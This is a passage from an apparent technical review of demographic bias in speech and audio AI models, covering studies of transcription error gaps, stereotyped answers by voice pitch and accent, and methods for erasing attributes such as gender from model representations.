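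The gaps in the early layers are small because those layers transcribe everyone so badly that no group can do much better than another. They are not a sign of fairness. The growth afterwards is more informative, because the gap would have shrunk if each layer had cut everyone's errors by the same proportion. Instead, the speakers who already had the lowest error rates improved the most.

Herron and colleagues fine-tuned the models to transcribe English, which lowered the error rate but left the bias about the same. Adding classifiers that reward speaker information in the middle layers and penalise it in the later ones also made little difference. A model pretrained only on French showed the same pattern, so a shortage of accented English in pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

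Gender made a negligible difference to transcription errors, but averages can hide gaps within a group. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites earlier research in which recognisers did worst on women who spoke minority dialects.

### Misplaced sounds or scattered sounds

The linear layers could have caused some of the gap if they had learned mainly how one group pronounces words. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026), tested for this with individual speech sounds. It distinguishes two kinds of error. An encoder may put one group's "t" in a different place from everyone else's, so that a classifier trained on the majority misses it. Or it may put the "t" in the right place on average but scatter the examples more widely, so that more of them land among other sounds.

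If the first kind of error occurs, a classifier trained only on children, for example, should do better on other children. The researchers tested this with recordings of 951 speakers and six encoders, training linear classifiers on one group at a time and on balanced groups of the same total size. Training only on children didn't improve results for any group, including children. Training on speakers of the same dialect group helped a little, mostly in early layers. In the layers that recognised speech sounds well, the same groups did better regardless of the training data.

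To measure scatter, the researchers took 30 examples of each speech sound from each speaker and computed the squared distance from each example to its three nearest neighbours. Sounds were more scattered for children than for adults, and for African American speakers than for white speakers. By the final layers, most speech sounds were also more scattered for Latino and Asian speakers than for native speakers. Men and women did not differ significantly. In every model, more scattered sounds were harder to classify.

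Scatter therefore explains more of the unfairness than misplacement does, although the evidence is a correlation. Software marked where each sound began and ended. If it was less precise for children or for unfamiliar accents, that alone would scatter their sounds. The comparison between Black and white speakers is the weakest because only 98 speakers had ethnicity labels.

These results also suggest why removing speaker information has not made transcription fairer. Removing it could help if the encoder stored each group's sounds in separate places, but it does not reduce scatter. An attribute's readability is also a poor guide to the error gap. Gender is the easiest attribute to read from these encoders, but the transcription gap between men and women is negligible. Error rates differed between ethnic groups even though ethnicity was barely readable in the research group's earlier experiments.

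### Balanced data is not enough

Fine-tuning a model on equal amounts of data from each group does not always make it treat them equally. *Balanced Fine-Tuning Is Not Enough*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this with wav2vec 2.0 and a second type of speech model, and precision and recall still differed sharply between groups. Precision is the share of clips given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of a class's clips that the model labels correctly. A further procedure, which finds groups the model treats differently without needing demographic labels, nearly eliminated the gaps for gender but only partly reduced those for ethnicity and economic class.

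The result is less relevant to transcription than the title suggests, because the models' task was to predict gender, ethnicity and economic class. Uneven scores would also be expected from a weak signal. A classifier that barely detects economic class will tend to favour one answer, which gives that class high recall and low precision even if the training data is balanced. Herron and colleagues found no consistent signal for socio-economic background in similar models. The experiment is better evidence that balancing data does not make a classifier perform evenly across classes than that pretraining left a hidden bias.

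### Different answers for the same words

To test for different treatment, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the voice. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, did this with eight audio language models, including two versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o Audio and Qwen2-Audio. They collected 1,370 clips of everyday speech, some recorded and some synthetic. They paired each clip of a man with one of similar length in which a woman of similar age said the same words in the same accent (British or American).

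The models heard one clip at a time and chose which of two terms better described the speaker. There were 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional", and 12 pairs of professions, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". In each pair, one term fitted a stereotype of men and the other a stereotype of women. The measure of bias is the log odds ratio:

LOR = log [ (N_mM × N_fF) / (N_fM × N_mF) ]

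N_mM is the number of times the model gave a male speaker the male-stereotyped term, and N_fF is the number of times it gave a female speaker the female-stereotyped term. The other two counts are of answers that went against stereotype. Zero means the voice made no systematic difference, and a positive value means the answers followed the stereotype.

Suppose a model hears 100 men and 100 women, and for each group picks the stereotyped term 58 times and the other term 42 times. The odds ratio is (58 × 58) / (42 × 42) = 1.91, and its natural logarithm is 0.65. That is close to the highest score in the study, 0.63, which Gemini 2.5 Pro received for professions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.34 for adjectives. Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant bias.

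So even the most biased model came nowhere near sorting every man into one job and every woman into another. But a small bias can matter when the same model answers millions of people, and the bias was larger when the models wrote freely. Holtermann and colleagues played pairs of clips with identical words, one spoken by a man and one by a woman, and asked for a short profile of each speaker. The odds of Gemini 2.5 Pro using "authoritative" and "analytical" were about ten times as high in its profiles of men as in its profiles of women, which favoured "engaging" and "collaborative".

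Text can also reveal gender, so the researchers gave the models transcripts introduced by a common male or female first name. Bias was usually smaller than with voice, though GPT-4o Audio was the main exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score for professions was 0.23 with names and 0.63 with voice. Across the models, scores were higher with voice by an average of 0.14 for adjectives and 0.11 for professions. A name and a voice are different kinds of cue, so the comparison doesn't prove that sound itself makes a model more prejudiced. For users, the difference may be larger in practice, because people rarely type their first name before a question but can hardly avoid revealing their voice when they speak.

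Models that were better at recognising a speaker's gender were also more biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 99% of men and of women, while Llama-Omni and Voxtral, which had no significant bias, were right 36% and 53.5% of the time. This link is partly almost inevitable, since a model that can't tell male from female voices can't consistently favour either. It is more informative that the speaker's gender affected the answers of most of the models that could tell them apart. The comparison excludes GPT-4o Audio because it refused to name the speaker's gender, but refusing doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In the test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o's promotion advice differed between male and female voices.

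The researchers then tested whether a voice's pitch affects the models' choices. They sorted the clips into eight bands by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the female-stereotyped profession for 49.9% of the clips in the lowest band and 68.2% in the highest. Next, they lowered the pitch of the highest band step by step to match the lowest and repeated the test with adjectives. The share of female-stereotyped adjectives fell to 47.1%, almost the same as the 46.6% for naturally low voices. Other models showed a similar shift.

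The words had not changed, so the sound of the voice must have caused the difference. The experiment can't separate the effect of pitch from that of perceived gender, because the models also classified fewer of the lowered voices as female. It also doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

Bias could keep people from using voice systems. Holtermann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans, half of them aged 60 or over. About a third (34%) said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them, but 43.6% said they would avoid a system that inferred attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (42.8%) than among daily users (8.3%), and women were more concerned than men. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and people recruited through an online platform are probably more comfortable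 with technology than those whom voice access would help most.

### Open-ended requests

Few users ask a model to label them "logical" or "emotional". In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave 12 audio models five requests closer to everyday use: a story about an imaginary person, hobbies the speaker might enjoy, a review of the speaker as a job candidate, a casting memo and a shopping profile. The gender test used recordings of 91 actors speaking the same sentences, and the accent test used recordings of 406 people with six first languages reading the same paragraph.

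A second language model extracted the key facts from each answer, such as the occupation or the suggested hobbies. A person who checked a sample agreed with 97.2% of them. The bias score measures how far the distribution of these facts differs between groups. With two groups, it reduces to

nTVD = 100 × ½ Σ |P₁(v) − P₂(v)|

where P₁(v) and P₂(v) are the shares of answers with the value v in each group. If a model suggests cooking to half of the women and hiking to the other half, but cooking to 20% of the men and hiking to 80%, the score is 30. That is the percentage of answers for one group that would have to change to match the other.

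| Request | Average score, gender | Average score, accent |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby suggestions | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Story | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Shopping profile | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Casting memo | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Job candidate review | 1.9 | 2.3 |

All 12 models had statistically significant differences in at least four of the ten combinations of request and attribute. The significance test shuffled whole speakers between groups, not single clips, so a few unusual voices could not easily create a false result. DeSTA tended to suggest cooking or yoga to women, and hiking or martial arts to men. Its score for hobbies and gender was 46, the highest in the study. A score of 46 means the distributions for women and men overlap by about 54%, although Lin and colleagues describe them as barely overlapping.

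The low scores for the job review are limited evidence of equal treatment, because most models called nearly every candidate moderately competent and recommended average pay, which is even-handed but ignores the candidate. The actors' neutral sentences contained nothing to assess, and real interview answers might have produced larger differences. The high scores for hobbies may be slightly inflated because the prompt asked the model to use "the implicit context from the audio". This encourages the model to guess who is speaking, which makes some stereotyping likely.

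The accent results were similar on a second collection with 24 speakers. Hobby suggestions again had the highest average score and job reviews the lowest, and models that were more biased on one collection tended to be more biased on the other (rank correlation 0.76).

### Accents a model cannot name

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that cannot identify an accent also treats accents equally. They used voice-cloning software to speak 40 questions in six English accents, with a male and a female voice for each, and made a second version of every question with hesitations. They played all 960 recordings to three models and collected 2,880 answers.

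When asked to name the accent, the models were right 19.4% of the time, where guessing would score 16.7%. They called 95% of the speakers mainstream American. Yet the Eastern European voices tended to get less helpful answers, which were just as polite but often vaguer and shorter.

The strength of the evidence depends on the method. When another language model scored every answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, accent made no significant difference (p = 0.33). In direct comparisons of two answers to the same question, answers to the Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192 times, a significant difference. When 18 people chose the best and worst of four answers without knowing the accents, they ranked the answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those to American ones. The Eastern European female voice had the lowest average score, 3.15, compared with 3.62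 for the southern British female voice.

This is a warning sign more than a finding, because each combination of accent and gender had only one cloned voice. An odd recording or a synthesis fault could look like a bias against Eastern European women. Some of the difference may also come from poorer speech recognition rather than different treatment. LFM2-Audio, the model whose helpfulness varied most with accent, had a word error rate of 57% for the Eastern European voices and 15% for the southern British ones, although it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest of the three, transcribed all the accents well and gave only 4 of the 879 answers that scored 1 or 2.

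The researchers' warning against using accent identification as a fairness test is better supported. An encoder may retain accent information that does not appear in the language model's answers, as happened to some extent with gender in Qwen2-Audio, so a wrong answer to "What accent is this?" is weak evidence that accent has no influence.

### Tasks that need the attribute

Removing speaker information can also make a system less fair, because some tasks need it. For example, translating speech into some languages requires choosing words that match the speaker's gender. Fucci and colleagues tested this on recordings where the voice was the only clue to the correct form, and their separate results for men and women show what a model does when it lacks that clue.

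SeamlessM4T, which retained the least information about gender, usually defaulted to the masculine, using the correct form for 90% of the words that referred to men but only 14% of those that referred to women. ZeroSwot also did better for men (75%, against 51% for women). So did the model trained only on speech translation (92% against 79%), so even a clear gender signal did not fully overcome the tendency to use masculine forms.

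ZeroSwot had the best overall translation quality, so a developer choosing by quality alone would have picked a model that misgendered women about half the time. A model with no clue to gender has to guess, and masculine forms are probably more common in its training text.

A translation model that infers gender from pitch will misgender some people whose voices are not typical of their gender, including some transgender speakers. Fucci and colleagues also note that relying on biometric cues for automatic decisions conflicts with broader ethical principles. They suggest using outside knowledge instead, and an app could ask users which gendered forms they prefer.

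### What happens when the information goes

The most direct way to test whether retained information causes unequal treatment is to remove it from the encoder and see what changes. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, did this for gender in three audio language models. (This is not the Al-Ali team that studied federated learning.) They attached a gender classifier to the encoder's output and trained the encoder against it, using the same gradient reversal as Herron and colleagues' probes. At the same time, they trained the model on ordinary audio tasks to preserve its other abilities. They then repeated Holtermann and colleagues' test with pairs of stereotyped terms.

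| Model | Named gender correctly | Stereotype score (LOR) | General audio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5% → 46.0% | 0.40 → 0.10 | 42.1% → 46.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9% → 54.5% | 0.24 → 0.10 | 75.0% → 71.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 96.4% → 50.8% | 0.25 → 0.18 | 75.3% → 73.5% |

Bias fell in all three models, but least in Nemotron, where the removal was least complete. Nemotron refused to name the gender in 37% of cases, but it was right in 81% of the answers it gave and still used the correct pronoun for 72% of speakers. Al Ali and colleagues then tried to restore gender recognition while keeping bias low, by training models to recognise gender but answer like the gender-blind versions unless asked about it. The models regained recognition, but most of the bias also returned, with the stereotype score rising back to between 0.21 and 0.23 in all three.

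This is the best evidence so far that information retained in an encoder contributes to different treatment. The researchers compared each altered model with its original, not with a copy that had the same extra training but no gender penalty, so the extra training could account for some of the drop. The remedy also had a drawback like the one in translation. Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron used the wrong pronoun for speakers more often, while Qwen3-Omni tended to avoid pronouns.

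Most of the causal evidence concerns gender. For accent, the results from open-ended requests in *VIBE* are reasonable evidence that models respond to how people sound, but none of these studies removed accent from an encoder and checked whether the difference in responses went away. All the tests of unequal treatment used recorded or synthetic clips, so they show how models tend to behave, not whether real applicants lost jobs or real users got worse advice.

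The harm from transcription errors is better documented, but its link to retained attributes is weak. Millions of people depend on dictation and captions, error rates differ widely between groups of speakers, and users have described how the errors affect them. However, penalising models for encoding speaker information did not narrow these gaps, and the attributes that can be read from a model do not predict where the gaps appear. A developer who removes gender from an audio model can reasonably expect fewer stereotyped answers, but not better transcripts for the speakers the model already transcribes badly.

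## Can an attribute be erased from a representation?

A developer who wants to remove an attribute can retrain the encoder, as Al Ali and colleagues did with gender, or edit its representations afterwards. Editing takes much less work because it needs only labelled representations and a short calculation. It can stop linear probes from reading the attribute on the data the developer used. Nonlinear probes can often still read it, and methods that prevent this tend to remove more of the other information in the representations.

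### Projecting out one direction

Suppose a linear probe predicts a speaker's gender from a representation x by computing w · x, where w is a list of weights scaled to length one. The product measures how far x lies along the direction w. Subtracting that part erases the direction:

x′ = x − (w · x)w

If x = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · x is 2.6 and x′ is (1.44, −1.08). The probe's score is zero for x′ and every other erased representation, so it can no longer distinguish men from women.

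A new probe can usually still predict gender after one direction is removed from a representation, because many directions carry some information about gender. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, identified the direction that logistic regression uses to predict gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. After they removed it, a new probe still got gender right 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.1% before.

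Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this by repeating the step with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing. This is iterative null-space projection, the procedure that Elazar and colleagues used to test what BERT relies on. (A probe's null space is the set of representations that it scores as zero.)

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to erase gender from vectors for words that lean towards men or women, such as names and job titles. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear probe's accuracy on gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy.

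The procedure also removes much of the representation. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds to erase parts of speech from BERT. This removed 360 of its 768 dimensions, yet a probe still predicted part of speech better than always guessing the most common class. For gender in word vectors, removing a single well-chosen direction can be enough. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction joining the average vectors of the two groups. This hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the procedure did and disturbed the similarities between other words less, although the 35 rounds did better on one standard test of bias.

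### Equal averages

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear probe can do better than giving everyone the same answer if and only if every group has the same average representation.

The proof uses the fact that a linear probe's score for a group's average representation is the average of its scores for the members. Because the usual training losses are convex, the probe's average loss over a group is at least the loss it would have if every member got the group's average score. So if all groups have the same average representation, the probe can't beat a constant answer. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe can lower its loss by putting a little weight on the difference.

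Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the data. Subtract the overall average μ and multiply by a matrix W, so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
2. Find the directions that covary with the label, and collect them as perpendicular columns of length one in a table U. Two groups give one direction, and k groups give at most k − 1.
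3. Take the part of each representation that lies along those directions, undo the whitening, and subtract the result.

In symbols,

P = W⁻¹UUᵀW

x′ = x − P(x − μ)

so the erased representation keeps only the I − P part of x, measured from the average.

Whitening matters because some numbers in a representation indicate the attribute more reliably than others. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, a and b, which average zero and are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Men score 1 higher than women on both, on average. Ordinary projection subtracts 0.5a + 0.5b from each number, and LEACE subtracts 0.2a + 0.8b. Either subtraction makes the group averages equal. LEACE gives b more weight because b varies less for other reasons. It therefore changes the representations less, with an average squared distance of 1.6 instead of 2.5.

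Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured how well a classifier predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, so most of the gain in fairness was lost.

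Erasing an attribute at one layer may not last, since Krishnan and colleagues found that the next layer of a speech model made gender linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues erased at every layer of a language model, fitting each eraser to representations that had already passed through the earlier erasers. Removing part-of-speech information this way from a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions had no effect, so the loss rose because the model's predictions depended on part-of-speech information.

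### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose a representation is a single number, which is −1 or +1 equally often in one group and always 0 in the other. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns a weight of zero. A probe that can square the number gets 1 for everyone in the first group and 0 for everyone in the second, which separates the groups perfectly.

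Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers only those trained with a convex loss. With groups of equal size, a hand-picked cut-off at 0.5 would still classify 75% of people correctly, although equal averages ensure that such training will not find it.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows the same failure in two dimensions, where a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. Its alternative matches each element of one group with an element of the other, so no probe can tell the groups apart.

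Real representations behave much like the toy example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image encoders, using photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as smiling or high cheekbones. The results were averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, one to erase and one to keep.

A linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser, but the method guarantees this result, so an auditor learns nothing from it. On new photographs, linear probes had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, and a small neural network had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90. Krishnan and colleagues similarly used a nonlinear probe to detect gender in speech models after linear erasure.

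### Four ways to judge a removal

An eraser splits a representation into the part it removes and the part it keeps. Naowarat and colleagues, who work at the University of Edinburgh, proposed four measurements to show how clean the split is:

- retention, the accuracy of a probe for the attribute on the removed part;
- residual information, which they call leakage, the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the part that remains;
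- purity, a probe's error rate for some other property on the removed part;
- interference, the error rate for that other property on the part that remains.

High retention and low residual information mean that the eraser removed all of the attribute, and high purity and low interference mean that it removed nothing else.

The researchers fitted the eraser on one set of data, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. Studies of erasure often fit the eraser and train the probes on the same data, where LEACE's guarantee holds automatically. The researchers compared LEACE with four other ways of choosing which part of the representation to remove, and with a random baseline. They studied gender and 28 professions in BERT, and 39 speech sounds and 40 speakers in HuBERT, using single frames from layer 11 of 12.

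The table compares LEACE with the directions that logistic regression finds. The "ideal" rows give the score of a perfect split. The other property is profession for gender and gender for profession. Speech sounds and speaker are paired in the same way.

| Removed | Method | Retention | Residual information | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | Ideal | 99.1% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
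| | Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| | LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Profession, BERT | Ideal | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |
| | Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| | LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Speech sounds, HuBERT | Ideal | 87.8% | 7.8% | 97.3% | 20.1% |
| | Logistic regression | 87.0% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 22.6% |
| | LEACE | 82.6% | 29.6% | 94.3% | 21.2% |
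| Speaker, HuBERT | Ideal | 79.9% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 12.2% |
| | Logistic regression | 47.3% | 63.0% | 73.8% | 12.4% |
| | LEACE | 48.9% | 54.4% | 88.3% | 12.5% |

Both methods find a part of BERT that predicts gender almost perfectly, but only LEACE leaves little gender information outside it. A representation can therefore contain several directions that each predict an attribute almost perfectly. Researchers who study the shape of such directions usually choose them only by how much information about the attribute they retain, so their conclusions may hold for one direction and not another.

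How much erasing one attribute damages others also depends on which one is erased. Removing gender from BERT raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Erasing gender removes one direction, while erasing the 28 professions removes 27, which are more likely to overlap with gender. A developer who tests only whether erasing gender damages profession would miss this overlap.

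Fine-tuning made gender harder to erase. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, a probe could still predict gender with 68.5% accuracy after LEACE erasure, even though its accuracy before erasure was slightly lower than on the original model (96.1% against 99.1%).

### Voices the eraser has not heard

LEACE was least effective at erasing speaker identity. After it removed the directions that separate 40 people, a probe still identified 40 other people correctly in 54.4% of frames, down from 79.9%. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same speakers that the probe learned, accuracy fell to 2.7%, the same as guessing. LEACE's guarantee therefore holds only for the voices it was fitted on.

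Speech sounds form a fixed list, so an eraser can be fitted on all of them. It can't be fitted on every voice, and the differences among 40 people may not be the ones that distinguish the next 40. The researchers tried fitting the eraser on 1,172 speakers and removing more dimensions.

| Dimensions removed (of 768) | Speaker accuracy afterwards | Error rate for speech sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 12.2% |
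| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Removing 500 dimensions raises the error rate for speech sounds from 12.2% to 17.1%. Naowarat and colleagues call the damage low up to that point, but it amounts to two fifths more errors, and the speaker can still be identified more than twice as often as by guessing. Removing 100 dimensions is a better tradeoff, since it cuts speaker accuracy by more than two thirds with almost no damage to speech sounds. Searching other layers did not help. In HuBERT's early layers, the removed part identified speakers better, but so did the part that remained.

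Earlier studies found that speech models keep speakers and speech sounds in nearly perpendicular directions, and that erasing speakers leaves speech sounds almost intact. The experiment used the same erasure method and confirmed the second result. But a probe could read speech sounds with 61% accuracy from the supposed speaker directions, so those directions did not encode only the speaker.

Identity is the hardest attribute to erase. A two-valued attribute such as gender requires removing only one direction, and the accuracy of linear probes for gender fell to near chance in Krishnan and colleagues' speech models. But erasing gender alone gives limited privacy if the representation still identifies the speaker, because anyone who recognises a voice probably knows the person's gender.

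Even a simple attribute takes a fair amount of data to erase. He and colleagues show that, when the attribute is easy to read, some gap between group averages remains on new data after erasure. The squared size of this gap is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser. With 768 dimensions and only 100 labelled people, much of the direction the eraser removes is noise. This would affect rare groups most, such as speakers with an uncommon accent.

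Erasers fitted in one language don't transfer reliably to another. Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, removed gender from representations of biographies using only English examples and a covariance method that omits whitening. In multilingual BERT, the gap in how well men's and women's professions were recognised fell from 27.6 to 23.1 points on German biographies. In Llama 3.1, the gap stayed at about 27 points on German and 25 on French. They got better results by fitting one projection for each combination of available languages and applying the projections in sequence.

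### Matching whole distributions

To stop nonlinear probes, an eraser has to make the groups alike in every respect and not just on average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a projection trained to shrink the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. It compares pairs of people using a similarity

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The distance is

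MMD² = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

In the toy example with σ = 1, these averages are 0.57, 1 and 0.61, so MMD² is about 0.35. It is above zero even though the group means are identical. Only a projection that deletes the number would bring MMD² to zero, and it would also delete anything else the number encodes.

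The same bargain appears in real data. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, lets the developer choose how many dimensions to keep, and it works best after LEACE has removed the linear signal. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, used a different approach. They train an encoder e that turns the representation x into an erased version, and a decoder d that has to rebuild x from the erased version and the attribute c. The loss is

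L = ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the two things are independent, and λ sets its weight. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the erased version can drop it without making the reconstruction worse, but it has to keep everything else.

The table shows how often nonlinear classifiers correctly predicted gender and profession from BERT's representations of biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. FaRM and KRaM are older nonlinear erasure methods that Saillenfest and Lemberger ran for comparison.

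| Method | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

Simai and colleagues' figures come from their own tests, so small differences from the other rows mean little. A lead of eight points or more over the rest is probably real, and their method also beat its closest competitor on representations from GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama models. But the ranking can change with the data. On tweets, FaRM did better than LEOPARD both at keeping sentiment and at erasing whether the writer used African American English.

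Simai and colleagues also prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together remove the attribute completely and keep everything else. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the remaining content, which is not true of biographies because some professions are mostly male and others mostly female. In a simulation, small violations of this assumption caused only small losses. Training does not achieve perfect reconstruction and independence, so for any real model the evidence of erasure is still that the probes the researchers tried did badly.

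There may be no general way to erase an attribute from a representation. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting a representation against every nonlinear probe without damaging it requires detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain an attribute in something like encrypted form, where neither a probe nor an eraser could find it in practice.

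### Erasing during training

Adversarial training pits the encoder against a classifier that tries to predict the attribute. The classifier learns to predict it as well as it can, while the encoder learns to do its main task and make the classifier fail:

L_encoder = L_task − λL_classifier

A gradient-reversal layer, which Herron and colleagues used in speech models, is the usual way to train both at once.

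An encoder trained until a classifier can no longer detect an attribute has learned only to defeat that classifier, and the attribute may remain. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which new classifiers of the same design could often still extract demographic information from text representations after such training. Voice anonymisers also looked much safer when tested against a classifier that had not adapted to them. After Al Ali and colleagues retrained audio models, the models could name a speaker's gender only about half the time, but this is weaker evidence of removal than the failure of a newly trained classifier would be.

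A developer can train a model to keep an attribute where it is easy to switch off, instead of removing it. *An Attribute-Aligned Strategy for Learning Speech Representation* (2021) describes training a model on emotion and speaker recognition together, while dropping out parts of the representation in a fixed order. This orders the values in the representation from most related to emotion to most related to identity. An emotion recogniser can then blank out the identity end, and a speaker-verification system can blank out the emotion end. One model serves both purposes, but the developer has to decide in advance which attributes to separate.

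A developer whose system passes speech to a language model also has to choose the stage at which to apply the mask. Sepanta and Brutti (2026), in *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, trained classifiers to predict demographic and emotional attributes at several stages of such systems, then masked selected attributes. How well the classifiers and the masking worked depended on both the stage and the attribute.

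Testing one stage therefore gives little information about the rest of the system. In ZeroSwot, one of the translation models that Fucci and colleagues probed, the adapter removed much of the gender information that the encoder had kept. Masking the language model's input does not protect copies of the encoder's output that a server has already stored, so a mask meant to protect users from the operator must be applied before anything leaves the device.

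### When the attribute predicts the answer

Erasure reduces task performance most when the attribute and the task are related. Shao and colleagues built a dataset of programming forum posts in which the task is to predict whether a post is helpful and the attribute to erase is the author's reputation. Upvotes determine the helpfulness label and much of the reputation, so erasing reputation also removes much of the information about helpfulness.

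He and colleagues proved that some cost is unavoidable for linear probes. Take a task with two answers, such as ill or healthy, and an attribute that a person either has or lacks. Suppose a linear score for illness is fair in the sense that, among ill people, it has the same average with or without the attribute, and likewise among healthy people. Let d be the difference between the average scores of ill and healthy people, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of people who are ill among those with and without the attribute. The average scores of the two attribute groups then differ by

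(π₁ − π₀)d

Linear erasure requires this difference to be zero. If illness is more common in one group, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so d must be zero, and the score no longer gives any information about illness. The alternative is to give up fairness and lower the scores of ill people who have the attribute.

They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has already had invasive treatment. Doctors use the tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives the AUC for the encoder RAD-DINO. The last column shows their variant of LEACE, which erases information about the tube separately among images with and without a collapsed lung.

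| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE worked as the proof predicts. The linear probe got much worse at detecting collapsed lungs, and cases with a tube went from the easiest to detect to the hardest. The neural network got only slightly worse, because the information was still there in nonlinear form.

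The chest tube also remained detectable. The last row shows that the representation reveals information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gives, since the diagnosis can't distinguish patients who share it. An auditor who only compared the 0.804 with the AUC of 0.886 obtainable from the diagnosis alone could miss this. An older method, which subtracts the average effect of the attribute from each representation, made a neural network better at finding the tube among patients with the same diagnosis than it had been on the unaltered representations.

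Erasing within each diagnosis avoided most of the damage to the linear probe and protected patients about as well by that measure. This evidence covers only one pair of labels and includes very few images with a tube but no collapsed lung. On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly related, the improvement was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

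A speech developer would face a similar choice with accent. If dialect survives fine-tuning because it helps the model identify words, as Herron and colleagues suspect, erasing it should make transcription worse, perhaps most of all for speakers whose accents differ most from the average. The variant by He and colleagues would keep whatever information about the attribute the task reveals, but it needs labels for both the task and the attribute, and it suits recipients who are entitled to the task's answer. An eavesdropper who has only the representation could learn more about the attribute than after ordinary LEACE, as the AUCs of 0.857 and 0.804 for the chest tube show.

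## Can interpretability tools locate and control these attributes?

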